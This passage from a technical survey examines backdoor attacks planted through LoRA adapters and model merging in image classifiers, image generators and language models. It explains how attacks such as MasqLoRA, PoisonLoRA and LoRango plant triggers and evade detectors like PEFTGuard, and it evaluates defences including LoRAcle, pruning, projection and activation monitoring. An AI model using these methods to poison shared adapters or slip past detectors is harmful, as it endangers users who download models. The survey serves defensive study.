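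The result supports the basic idea of LoBAM, but Pawlak and colleagues fully fine-tuned the image encoders of CLIP models and did not test LoRA. They mention LoBAM only as related work.

They also explain why BadMerging survives merging so well. They distinguish injected triggers, such as a fixed white square, from inherent triggers, which an attacker optimises to exploit a weakness already present in the pre-trained model. An injected trigger does nothing unless one of the merged models contains the backdoor. BadMerging's trigger is inherent, and it could fool even a merged model built only from clean models. In merges of models for different tasks, adding more clean models did not weaken it.

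Backdoor attacks are harder when the merged models were all trained for the same task, because the clean models have all learned to classify the pictures correctly. Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, each with a coefficient of 0.1. BadMerging's attack success rate was 27% on CIFAR-100 and 84% on ImageNet100. Zhang and colleagues had reported more than 90% in their same-task merges. Part of the difference may come from the choice of target class, since Pawlak and colleagues averaged over five target classes and the results varied considerably among them.

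To strengthen the attack, they introduced the sparse backdoor vector. The attacker subtracts each of five clean models from a backdoored one and keeps only the weight changes that have the same sign in all five results. This raised BadMerging's ASR to 97% on CIFAR-100 and almost 100% on ImageNet100. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen changes gave only 36% on CIFAR-100. With six models instead of ten, the method raised the ASR of a fixed patch from below 1% to 100%.

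Pawlak and colleagues attribute the improvement to agreement in sign, but amplification may explain part of it. Their printed algorithm adds the five vectors without dividing by five, so the changes it keeps are about five times their usual size. A random selection only partly controls for amplification, because changes with conflicting signs partly cancel out in the sum. Multiplying one ordinary backdoor vector by five would separate the two explanations, but their main comparison does not include this test.

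Their defence reverses the attack. The person merging the models trains a backdoor with a white square as its trigger, calculates its backdoor vector and subtracts part of that vector from the merged model. This doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger, target or data. The defence relies on different backdoors changing the weights in similar ways.

Subtracting half of this vector lowered BadMerging's ASR from 27% to 11% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to 51% on ImageNet100, and reduced clean accuracy by about 0.7 points. Against the sparse backdoor vector, the same subtraction lowered the ASR from 97% to 65% on CIFAR-100 but left it at 99% on ImageNet100. The paper lists identical results after the defence for attacks built from four and from five vectors, so these two figures may be a copying error. Subtracting only 30% of the white-square vector left the ASR on CIFAR-100 at 95%. Pawlak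 and colleagues describe the method as a simple baseline for further work.

Zhu and colleagues later ran the missing LoRA test by trying the defence on LoBAM. They subtracted much more, twice the difference between a backdoored vector and a clean one.

| Set of tasks | ASR before | ASR after | Average clean accuracy before | Average clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (car class) | 86% | 9% | 58% | 39% |
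| Second (car class) | 93% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Third (CIFAR-10 class) | 100% | 9% | 69% | 63% |

The remaining 9% on CIFAR-10 is about chance level. The same defence left fully fine-tuned BadMerging with an ASR of 64% on the first set of tasks, so the LoRA backdoor was easier to remove there. But subtraction also removed much of what the merged model had learned. On that set, accuracy fell by 20 points, which would make the defence hard to use.

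## Poisoned LoRA adapters for image generators

In an image generator, the trigger is usually a word or phrase in the user's prompt. Simply training a LoRA on poisoned pictures and captions often fails to plant a backdoor in a generator, although the same approach almost always works on classifiers. Attackers have had much more success by changing how the model represents the trigger.

### How a LoRA changes an image generator

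A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps. A text encoder, often CLIP's, first converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors called embeddings. At each step, a denoising network estimates the noise in the current image and removes some of it. Its cross-attention layers match parts of the image to the prompt's embeddings, which is how the text influences the picture. As *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, the network works on a compressed version of the image, and an autoencoder converts the result to pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, the denoising network is a U-Net.

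A user who wants a particular character or painting style downloads a LoRA, loads it alongside the base model and includes the LoRA's activation word in the prompt. (Civitai calls this a "trigger word", but it is unrelated to backdoors.) The user also chooses a strength, typically between 0 and 1, which multiplies the update BA. According to *Customization under Fire*, users often combine several LoRAs or load one into a different base model from the one its author used.

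### Earlier attacks on the base model

Most earlier attacks put the backdoor in the base model, so the victim had to download a compromised copy of the whole generator. *When LoRA Betrays* compares three kinds of these attacks, including BadT2I and personalisation attacks. BadT2I trains the model on a large amount of poisoned data. Personalisation attacks use methods for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, but they still take a lot of computation and often need conspicuous triggers.

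The third kind edits the weights directly. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changed 2.2% of Stable Diffusion's parameters within one second and reached an ASR of up to 100%. *REDEditing* (2025) describes the objective as making the edited cross-attention weights respond to the trigger text as the original weights responded to the target text, while changing the weights as little as possible.

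### Semantic conflict

*VillanDiffusion* (2023) used rank-4 LoRA to plant backdoors in a text-to-image model before *When LoRA Betrays*, whose conference abstract presents its attack, MasqLoRA, as the first to do so. *VillanDiffusion* used LoRA as an efficient way to train, though, not as a file to share. The researchers kept the text encoder frozen and tried ten triggers, each added to the end of a caption. The backdoor worked well when the trigger substantially changed the caption's embedding, but when the embedding hardly changed, the model became about equally likely to produce the attacker's picture with and without the trigger.

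*When LoRA Betrays* calls this kind of problem semantic conflict. In its main experiment, a LoRA was meant to produce a car for "a photo of a car" and a cat, dog or plane for "a photo of a cool car". The researchers poisoned 30% of the training samples. An ordinary LoRA trained on this data had an attack success rate of only 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. The two phrases have similar embeddings, so training on one pushes the model's response to the other in the wrong direction.

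Ordinary poisoning works on classifiers because the attacker can choose a visual trigger that normal pictures lack, as in the earlier rank-one example. A classifier backdoor also only has to raise one class score, whereas the image-generator backdoor has to produce a completely different picture.

Similar embeddings are probably not the only obstacle. Ordinary poisoning also failed in *Customization under Fire*, with an ASR of 0 to 1% in three tests. Two of those tests used an arbitrary secret string as the trigger, with no natural connection to a benign phrase. The attack poisoned 20% of the 50 training samples, so the LoRA had only about ten examples from which to learn the backdoor.

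### Moving the trigger towards the target concept

MasqLoRA trains LoRAs on both the text encoder and the U-Net. For poisoned samples, it adds a loss that changes the trigger's embedding directly:

L_embed = (1 − s_target)² + (1 + s_benign)²

Here s_target is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the trigger and the target concept, such as "cat", and s_benign is the similarity between those of the trigger and the benign concept, "car". Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Minimizing the loss moves the trigger's embedding towards "cat" and away from "car". Once the trigger's embedding is close to that of "cat", the U-Net can use its existing ability to draw cats.

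The paper describes the result as a precise alias for the target, but minimizing the loss formula would not quite produce one. The loss is zero only if the trigger matches "cat" and is the exact opposite of "car", which is impossible unless "cat" and "car" are opposites. If their similarity were 0.5, for example, a perfect alias would have a loss of 2.25. The minimum loss would be 0.5, reached when the trigger's similarity is only 0.5 to "cat" and −0.5 to "car". The attack also trains on pictures of the target, which may bring the trigger closer to it.

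The second change gives poisoned pictures more weight in the early denoising steps. The usual loss measures how well the network predicts the noise at a randomly chosen step t, where t = T is almost pure noise. MasqLoRA multiplies this loss by 1 + αt/T for poisoned pictures. The early steps, where t is high, determine the picture's overall shape and the later ones add detail, so once the model has drawn the outline of a car, it is too late to turn it into a cat.

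*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) supports this reasoning. In four other backdoored generators, the trigger's distinctive effect on the network appeared in the early steps.

The researchers chose α = 5, which also makes poisoned pictures count 3.5 times as much on average and raises their share of the total weight from 30% to 60%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra weight rather than its timing. Testing a constant weight of 3.5 would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test. Weighting mattered less than the embedding loss, without which the ASR was low.

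### How well MasqLoRA works

For each of the three targets, the researchers generated 5,000 pictures with the trigger and 5,000 without it. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general AI model from Google, to judge whether each triggered picture showed the target. The table gives averages over the targets.

| LoRA | ASR | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.4% | 15.54 | 32.26 | 0.117 |
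| MasqLoRA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.8% | 15.97 | 31.42 | 0.118 |
| Ordinary poisoning, SDXL | 4.9% | 15.49 | 32.31 | 0.114 |
| MasqLoRA, SDXL | 99.6% | 15.79 | 32.01 | 0.117 |

The last three columns measure pictures made without the trigger. FID compares the overall distribution of two sets of pictures, and LPIPS estimates how different two individual pictures look. Lower is better for both. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so higher is better. A benign LoRA scored 32.36 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 32.61 on SDXL, so MasqLoRA lowered the CLIP score by less than one point.

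Errors by the judge can't explain such a large gap in attack success rate, since cats and cars are easy to tell apart. However, the two LoRAs differed in size. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, MasqLoRA had 28 million parameters and the ordinary poisoned LoRA had 15 million. The size difference is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because MasqLoRA did poorly without its embedding loss.

It is less clear that the backdoor would stay hidden in normal use. The researchers measured benign behaviour in this experiment with a single prompt, "a photo of a car". CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so its embedding of "cool" cannot depend on the noun that follows. If training moves that embedding towards "cat", a prompt for "a cool jacket" might also produce a cat. The paper reports one such side effect, in which prompts for "car" alone began to produce cats when the embedding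 loss had too much weight. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* likewise found that poisoning a text encoder distorts related concepts even without the trigger.

In a second experiment, the researchers hid backdoors in LoRAs for six artistic styles. The backdoors were designed to generate six kinds of prohibited content, including nudity and gore, and the attack success rate ranged from 75% to 88%. The trigger was a common phrase that people add to prompts to get better images, so many ordinary users would set off the backdoor by accident and could report the LoRA.

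### Hiding a backdoor in a copy of a popular LoRA

*Customization under Fire* studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned imitation of a popular LoRA. Its attack, PoisonLoRA, has two versions.

One version trains a new LoRA to reproduce the original's style and to link an ordinary word to something the attacker wants to promote. For example, prompts that mention sportswear produce a particular brand's logo. The other version edits the cross-attention weights of an existing LoRA, much as EvilEdit edits a base model, so that a secret phrase has the same effect as a prohibited concept. This edit needs no images and took 17 seconds. The attack success rate was 86 to 98% for the first version and 85 to 100% for the second.

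Both versions also train the LoRA so that the attack still works after changes that users might make. At each training step, the attacker finds the small change to the LoRA's weights that would weaken the attack most, then trains the LoRA so that the attack works despite it. When the researchers moved LoRAs from the base model used in training to three others, the attack success rate was still 94 to 100%.

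A backdoor that inserted phishing content had an attack success rate near zero at LoRA rank 4 and above 95% at rank 32. An attacker can use rank 32 because the file is still small. Rank mattered less in the classifier benchmark, where a rank-8 LoRA had a success rate of nearly 100%.

The researchers uploaded private copies to Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese site for sharing models, and neither site flagged them. The sites moderate preview pictures and look for copied files, but do not inspect a LoRA's weights for hidden behaviour, so this is only weak evidence that the copies could evade such an inspection.

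### Loading several LoRAs together

*When LoRA Betrays* tested whether its backdoors still work when a user loads up to four LoRAs at once on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Number of MasqLoRAs | Object backdoor: ASR | Object backdoor: CLIP score | Style backdoor: ASR | Style backdoor: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
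| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

The style LoRAs interfered with one another more, and the quality of their benign pictures fell. However, every LoRA in this test was poisoned. A user is more likely to load one poisoned LoRA with several clean ones, a case the table does not cover.

*Customization under Fire* tested a merge of one poisoned LoRA and one benign LoRA at equal weights. The phishing backdoor's attack success rate was 76% with the trigger alone and 98% when the prompt also contained the poisoned LoRA's activation word. When the benign LoRA had 1.5 times the weight of the poisoned one, these rates fell to 29% and 75%.

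In another test, the researchers repeatedly merged the combined LoRA with more benign ones, and the attack success rate was still 100% after five rounds. If each round had averaged two LoRAs, the poisoned one would have ended up at 1/32 of its original strength, but in a separate test the phishing backdoor hardly worked at half strength. The merges therefore probably added the LoRAs without scaling them down, which makes the 100% success rate less surprising.

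An attacker can also make the combination itself the trigger. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of LoRAs that seem harmless separately but change the picture when a user loads both, whatever the prompt. The first LoRA adds a small signal δ to the input of certain layers. The second contains two opposing branches, whose combined output is roughly proportional to

φ(b + δ) − φ(b)

where φ is a non-linear function already in the model and b is the normal input. Without the first LoRA, δ is zero and the branches cancel out. With it, they no longer cancel, and the difference steers the picture towards the attacker's target.

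Loaded together, the two LoRAs had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL, compared with 2.8 to 4.6% for each LoRA alone. Testing each file separately would miss this attack. Adding four unrelated LoRAs left the ASR at 87 to 99%, depending on the target. However, the attacker has to persuade a user to load both files together, and the paper does not estimate how often this would happen.

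### Newer image generators

MasqLoRA may not transfer easily to newer models. *LoRango* repeated the attack and measured an ASR of 90.3% on SDXL, below the original 99.6%. On Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which use transformers instead of a U-Net, the ASR was only 20% (4 of 20 pictures) and 25% (5 of 20). The pair attack reached 95% and 80% in the same small test.

Stable Diffusion 3 is nevertheless vulnerable to a similar method. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adapters only on its text encoders, of which it has three. The adapters learned to give a prompt containing the trigger the embedding of a target prompt, and to leave the embeddings of clean prompts unchanged. The trigger was a letter replaced by an almost identical one from another alphabet.

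The attacker had to change only one encoder to replace an object, two to change the style or an action, and all three to replace the whole scene. The adapters had at most 11.4 million parameters, about 0.2% of the encoders' total. Their attack success rate was 99% for objects and whole scenes, 100% for styles and 77% for actions. Fully fine-tuning the encoders reached only 76% for actions, so the adapters' low rank does not explain the lower rate.

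This attack's success suggests that MasqLoRA did poorly on Stable Diffusion 3 because of how the researchers adapted the method, not because embeddings are generally hard to move. The two attacks also used different triggers, and a foreign letter is easier to distinguish from normal text than a common adjective.

### Looking for sudden changes in meaning

MasqLoRA is designed to reduce the similarity between related phrases such as "car" and "cool car". This is its main strength, but it also suggests a way to detect the attack. *When LoRA Betrays* proposes semantic probing, which measures the similarity between such phrases before and after loading a LoRA. If the similarity is 0.9 in the base model, a benign LoRA might lower it to 0.85, while a backdoored one might lower it to 0.3.

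The researchers found such a drop in both the text encoder and the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5, while a benign LoRA stayed close to the base model. They suggest testing common words around a LoRA's main subject, because an attacker is likely to choose a trigger that people often use. This would take much less computation than generating pictures for every possible prompt.

So far, researchers have demonstrated semantic probing only on an attack whose trigger they knew. The paper sets no threshold for a suspicious drop and does not measure how often the method misses a backdoor or flags a benign LoRA. False alarms are plausible because an honest author may choose an ordinary word as an activation word and give it a new meaning.

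The method could also miss attacks that do not move the trigger's embedding. PoisonLoRA's editing version changes cross-attention weights, and LoRango's pairs need no trigger phrase. Checking the weights directly avoids guessing the trigger, and *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) reports that this can reveal subjects hidden behind a trigger without generating images.

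## Detecting and removing backdoors in adapters and adapted models

Backdoor defences look for evidence in a model's outputs, weights or internal activations. Most image defences examine complete poisoned classifiers, while most methods for checking a downloaded adapter come from language-model research. Of the detectors below built for downloaded adapters, only PEFTGuard has been tested with images.

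### Reconstructing a trigger from the outputs

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class, so a small patch should be enough to move almost any picture into that class, whereas other classes should need a larger change. The defender needs some clean pictures and access to the model's gradients, and repeats these steps for every class c:

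1. Start with a random pattern p and a mask m, which assigns each pixel a value between 0 and 1.
2. Stamp the pattern on clean pictures. The pattern fully replaces a pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0.
3. Adjust m and p to minimise −log P(c | stamped picture) + λ‖m‖₁. The first term pushes the prediction towards class c, and the second, a constant times the sum of the mask's values, keeps the mask small.
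4. Record the size of the final mask.

The defender then looks for a class with an unusually small mask:

score = 0.6745 × (median size − size) / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The constant 0.6745 makes the score roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations, and a score above 2 counts as suspicious. Suppose nine classes have masks of 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 pixels, and the tenth has a mask of 12. The median is 59.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the tenth class scores 0.6745 × 47.5 / 2.5 = 12.8.

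The method assumes that the trigger is small and that no other class has one as small. Arazzi and Nocera tested it on poisoned classifiers, some with triggers that covered or slightly warped the whole picture. Its top candidate for the target class was correct only 35.1% of the time. It also failed on Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a faint pattern across the whole picture. In the poisoned CIFAR-10 classifiers, every class had a compact mask of about 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024. The true target's mask was the sixth smallest of ten in one network and the ninth smallest in another.

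Two later methods address some of these problems. K-Arm also reconstructs triggers but concentrates its computation on the classes that seem most likely to be backdoor targets. MM-BD works without any images. For each class, it searches for an input that maximizes the margin between that class's score and the scores of the others, then flags any class with an unusually wide margin.

For text, a defender can try a fixed set of phrases instead of optimising a trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used 42 prefixes to test poisoned LoRAs for a small language model. The trigger was a citation of one internet standard. Other citations from the same series activated the backdoor 96% of the time, but similar citations from other organisations did so only 17% of the time. A probe can therefore activate a backdoor without matching the trigger exactly, but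 its success depends on how it resembles the trigger.

Lelle's detector, tested only on text, separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when the probes included phrases related to the trigger. Without those phrases, it still caught 83 to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. An image version could stamp common patches on clean pictures and check whether any patch makes the model assign every picture to the same class.

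### LoRAcle: fitting a new LoRA towards each class

Arazzi and Nocera's method, LoRAcle, looks for a backdoor's shortcut in the model's weights. It is for an auditor who has a complete trained classifier and a small set of clean, labelled pictures, but who has no training data and does not know the trigger.

The auditor fits a fresh rank-8 LoRA towards each class in turn, for at most five passes over the data. The auditor then examines the update ΔW to one weight matrix W, in the first fully connected layer after the part of the network that extracts features. Two quantities matter for each class:

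E = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

C = ⟨W, ΔW⟩ / (‖W‖ × ‖ΔW‖)

E, the energy, is the size of the update relative to the existing weights. C, the alignment, is the cosine similarity between the update and those weights. If a backdoor has already made it easy for the model to predict a class, adapting the model further towards that class should take only a small update that aligns with the existing weights.

The auditor normalises both quantities across the classes, again with the median and MAD, and calculates

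P = z_C − z_E

The class with the highest P is the suspected target. For example, a class with a normalised alignment of 2.5 and a normalised energy of −2 scores 4.5. A class with the same alignment that needs a larger update, with a normalised energy of 1.5, scores only 1.

Across 405 tests, the combined score identified the target 86.7% of the time, compared with 67.2% for alignment alone and 73.3% for energy alone.

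Using a low rank for the new LoRA saves computation, but the detection signal doesn't depend on it. On 27 poisoned CIFAR-10 models, the share of correct identifications rose from 48% at rank 1 to 96% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 64. A full-rank update did as well as rank 64.

Arazzi and Nocera compared trained and untrained networks to check that energy reflects what a model has learned. In the trained networks, familiar pictures usually needed smaller updates than unfamiliar ones. AUC, which measures this separation (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), was 0.83 for one trained network and 0.99 for another. It was 0.21 and 0.25 for the untrained networks. These last two values are well below 0.5, which means the order had mostly reversed, although the paper describes them as chance. The main conclusion still holds because the untrained networks did not show the expected order.

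### Two probes and a measure of confidence

LoRAcle fits each class twice, once with the auditor's own images of that class (the clean probe) and once with synthetic images (the smooth probe). The auditor generates each synthetic image by repeatedly adjusting an image until the model assigns it to the class, with extra terms that keep it smooth.

If both probes point to the same class, the auditor treats that class as the target. If they disagree, the auditor sorts each probe's scores, cuts each list at its largest gap and keeps every class above either cut.

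The probes agreed on 69.7% of 89 poisoned models and were right in 98.4% of those cases. When they disagreed, a shortlist of about two classes contained the target 63.0% of the time. Overall, the procedure found 87.6% of the targets (its recall). Elsewhere in the paper, the recall of the same procedure is 95.5%, with no explanation of the difference.

Agreement among the probes is much weaker evidence when the auditor doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. On 48 clean models, the probes agreed on a supposed target 25% of the time, and 41.7% on datasets with ten classes. If 1 model in 100 were backdoored and these rates held, only about 3% of the models on which the probes agreed would contain a backdoor.

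### How well LoRAcle identifies the target

The main experiments used classifiers with 20% of their training data poisoned. They covered three convolutional networks and a vision transformer on four datasets of small images, including MNIST (handwritten digits). The table shows how often each method's top candidate was the true target.

| Models | LoRAcle | MM-BD | K-Arm | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
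| All models | 86.7% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 35.1% |
| ViT on CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT on MNIST | 86.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| ViT on GTSRB | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

LoRAcle's overall lead of 6.7 points over MM-BD is uncertain, because it is about 1.5 times its standard error and the published margins of error imply only about 90 tests of MM-BD. LoRAcle was more consistent, finding the target at least 66.7% of the time in every combination of network and dataset, whereas MM-BD never found it in one convolutional network on GTSRB.

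For vision transformers, the older methods MM-BD and K-Arm both averaged 83.3% across the three datasets, compared with 76.7% for LoRAcle. The older methods were tested on only about six models per dataset, so this difference could be chance, but there is no sign that LoRAcle is the better choice for these models.

Recall on CIFAR-10 also fell as the attacker poisoned less data, from 0.96 at a poisoning rate of 20% to 0.83 at 10%, 0.79 at 5% and 0.42 at 1%. At 1%, LoRAcle selected about three of the ten classes on average, so picking that many at random would have included the target class about 31% of the time.

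Another problem appeared on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The original score ranked the true target 180th in one network and 132nd in another, because adapting towards the target took an unusually large update instead of an unusually small one. Arazzi and Nocera attribute this to the target's share of the training data. With 10% poisoning, the target class had about 21 times as much data as an ordinary class, and the model could not represent such varied data compactly.

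Treating both unusually high and unusually low energy as suspicious, and using a rank-64 LoRA, moved the target to first and second place. The same change lowered accuracy on the smaller datasets from 86.7% to 78.3%. An auditor doesn't know the poisoning rate, so they can't be sure which version to use.

### How LoRAcle repairs a model

After choosing a class, the auditor reconstructs a trigger for it as Neural Cleanse does, using three random starts and keeping the smallest mask. If the mask is compact, the auditor stamps the trigger on clean pictures, gives them their true labels and trains a rank-8 LoRA on both stamped and unstamped pictures. The original weights stay frozen. If the mask covers a large area, the trigger probably does too, and the auditor fine-tunes on clean pictures instead.

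| Method | Mean clean accuracy after repair | Mean ASR after repair | Median ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAcle | 78.2% | 19.9% | 9.7% |
| ANP | 76.9% | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.6% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| I-BAU | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |

ANP and Fine-Pruning remove neurons. NAD retrains the model to imitate a cleaner teacher model, and I-BAU trains it to resist trigger-like changes. LoRAcle had the best balance between removing the backdoor and preserving accuracy, but the figures include only models whose target the auditor had already identified correctly. NAD and I-BAU could run on only two of the four network types, so their averages come from a different set of models.

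The gap between the mean and the median comes from a few severe failures. In one convolutional network, the repair lowered the ASR of a warping trigger only from 98% to 92%. On the CIFAR-10 vision transformers, the ASR fell from 98% to 31% for a small patch and from 98% to 7% for a blended pattern.

These figures may be better than a real auditor could achieve, because Arazzi and Nocera use the ASR to choose between repairs, and measuring it requires the trigger, which an auditor doesn't have. During the repair, they keep the version of the model with the lowest ASR, provided that it loses no more than five points of clean accuracy. They also repair each candidate class in turn when the probes disagree, and keep the repair that stops the attack. An auditor might use the reconstructed trigger instead, but the paper does not test how reliable that would be.

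Narcissus was the hardest case. LoRAcle's top candidate was the true target in only one of four CIFAR-10 networks, the same number as for MM-BD. When the researchers supplied the target, the repair lowered the attack success rate from about 100% to under 9% in the three convolutional networks. In the vision transformer, the repair worked only after they extended the LoRA to the MLP layers, and clean accuracy fell from 52% to 38%.

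That starting accuracy of 52% also suggests that this ViT differed greatly from the pre-trained ones people usually adapt, which can exceed 98% on CIFAR-10.

LoRAcle audits a complete poisoned model and uses the new LoRA only as a measuring tool. Someone who downloads an adapter could merge it into the base model and audit the result, but Arazzi and Nocera did not test backdoors planted through an adapter. Such a backdoor may be mainly in the attention layers, while LoRAcle examines a layer near the output.

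### Classifying adapters by their weights

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, train a classifier on many clean and poisoned adapters, then use it to label new ones. The classifier needs only the adapter's weights, so a user can check a downloaded adapter without running the adapted model or knowing its task.

The classifier's input is the product BA for every adapted query and value matrix, stacked into one array. BA has the same shape whatever the LoRA's rank, so a single classifier can handle several ranks. For ViT-B/16, the array contains 24 matrices of 768 × 768, or about 14 million numbers. A convolutional layer shrinks the array, and fully connected layers then classify it.

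Most of the 13,300 adapters in the study were for language models, where detection was nearly perfect in most tests. For the image test, Sun and colleagues trained 250 clean and 250 poisoned rank-16 LoRAs for a ViT on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a small white square in one corner. The poisoned adapters had an average attack success rate of 92.1% and an accuracy of 98.4% on clean images, compared with 98.5% for the clean adapters.

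PEFTGuard classified 99.67% of the test adapters correctly. The researchers trained the classifier three times and tested it on 100 adapters each time, so it made one mistake in 300 decisions.

However, all the poisoned image adapters had the same trigger and training task, so the classifier may have learned only what that attack does to the weights. In the language experiments, Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on one kind of text attack and tested it on another. Accuracy was between 50 and 64% in 11 of 12 combinations, where 50% is guessing. Training on three attacks with a modified procedure raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90 and 95%. They did not repeat this test with image triggers.

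The study also tests detection on Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, and reports 99.33% accuracy. The trigger was a phrase in the question, so this result concerns text backdoors in a multimodal model.

A classifier trained to detect poisoned adapters for one base model cannot be used on adapters for another model whose matrices have different dimensions. A user with a larger ViT would first have to train a new set of clean and poisoned adapters. In an experiment with language models, a classifier trained on 100 adapters reached 97% accuracy on a single attack.

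An attacker can also modify a finished adapter to evade detection. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains a classifier identical to PEFTGuard's and makes small changes to the adapter's weights until that classifier labels the adapter clean. At one setting, 65% of the modified language adapters evaded PEFTGuard, while their clean accuracy stayed at 97.1% and their ASR was still 79%. The researchers call PEFTGuard robust because stronger changes damaged the backdoor, but this milder setting would be good enough for many attackers.

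A simpler check might compare the sizes of the weight updates. Lelle divided each matrix's norm by a factor for its dimensions and measured how much the results varied across the adapter. This measure separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly (AUC 1.00) on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on a related model with 7 billion parameters. On a small model from another family, its AUC was 0.56, although the average norm separated the adapters perfectly.

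The thresholds also depended on rank. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A user would therefore need clean reference adapters with the same base model and rank as the adapter being checked. But the phrase probes worked on the larger model without adjustment.

### Pruning an adapter

Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Magnitude pruning, the simplest version, has four steps:

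1. List the adapter's weights by absolute value.
2. Choose a share to remove.
3. Set that share to zero, starting with the smallest values.
4. Measure clean accuracy and, if possible, the ASR.

If an adapter contains the values 0.50, −0.02, 0.30, 0.01 and −0.20, pruning the smallest 40% by magnitude removes 0.01 and −0.02. This works as a defense only if the backdoor needs small weights that the ordinary task can do without. There is no general reason to expect this. An attacker who amplifies the malicious update, as in LoBAM, may give the backdoor some of the largest weights in the adapter.

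Pruning a LoRA by zeroing entries in A and B keeps the rank of the update at r or below. Zeroing individual entries in the product BA usually raises the rank, so the pruned update may no longer fit into a LoRA file of the same size.

Fine-Pruning chooses which neurons to remove by their activity instead of the size of their weights. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that respond least, and fine-tunes what remains. The removed neurons may be used only for the trigger.

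In both cases, the user has to decide how much to remove without being able to measure the ASR. In the earlier image benchmark by Liu and colleagues, LoRA's ASR collapsed only after they pruned more than 60% of the adapter.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, pruned a poisoned rank-8 LoRA for a small language model by removing whole rank channels, each made up of one row of A and the matching column of B. Before pruning, the attack success rate over 20 variants of the trigger was 60.4%. Removing the least active channel lowered it to 49.2%, and removing the four least active lowered it to 0%. Removing two channels at random lowered it to 5.4%, so this backdoor seems to have been fragile.

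### Removing a direction from the weights

Fu and Gao also studied projection, which removes a direction from the adapter's output instead of individual weights. For each adapted layer, they measured how the adapter's output changed when they added a trigger to a prompt. They took the main direction of these changes, u, and replaced B with

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

After this edit, the adapter can no longer change the layer's output along u. The ASR fell from 60.4% to 0%, and the edit took a few seconds. Projection also lowered the ASR to 0% on four other language models, but on a sixth, Spark-X2.6-4B, it lowered the ASR only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

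The defender did not need the real trigger, because adding a polite phrase to the prompts gave nearly the same direction and also lowered the ASR to 0%. Fu and Gao explain this with the singular values of B. Multiplying any change by B amplifies it most along B's strongest output direction, so very different additions to the input can produce changes in roughly the same direction.

This explanation suggests that the method could also damage the ordinary task. With a polite phrase, it removes roughly the strongest direction of each layer's update, whether or not that direction contains a backdoor. In these adapters, the main direction of the trigger's effect overlapped substantially with the main direction for clean prompts. Fu and Gao tried a related method that protects the clean direction, but the ASR was still 27.5%.

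The researchers merged the repaired model's adapter into the base model, attached a new LoRA and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 100%. A clean base model had an ASR of 0% at the same point, so the repair had left behind something that made the backdoor easier to relearn.

The clean base model also reached 100% after the second pass. The attacker therefore needed only one fewer pass over five examples, which matters little to someone who never trains the model on untrusted data. The result is better evidence of what remains in the weights than of a new danger to users.

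Fu and Gao's improved method removes six directions from both sides of the update and adds directions from a clean adapter. The attack success rate was 25% after two passes but reached 100% after the third. None of these experiments used images.

Another repair mixes poisoned weights with clean pre-trained ones and then fine-tunes on clean data. In Sun and colleagues' test on a language task, this lowered the ASR from 100% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. Fine-tuning alone lowered the ASR to 9.8%, a much better result than LoRA achieved against the inherited backdoors in Luong and Chen's study, possibly because it could change the weights that contained the backdoor.

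### Monitoring activations

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the suspicious adapter but rejects inputs that seem to contain a trigger. It monitors the bottleneck activations Ax, the r numbers that A produces for each token.

For each adapted matrix, let M be the largest activation among the tokens in a prompt and ā the average. The spike score is

s = M × log(1 + M/ā)

The score is high when one token has a large activation and most others do not. If M is 10, the score is 17.9 when the average is 2 but only 7.5 when the average is 9.

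Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 clean prompts through it and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. The defender then standardises and averages these matrices' scores for each new prompt, and rejects the prompt if the average is far above the normal range.

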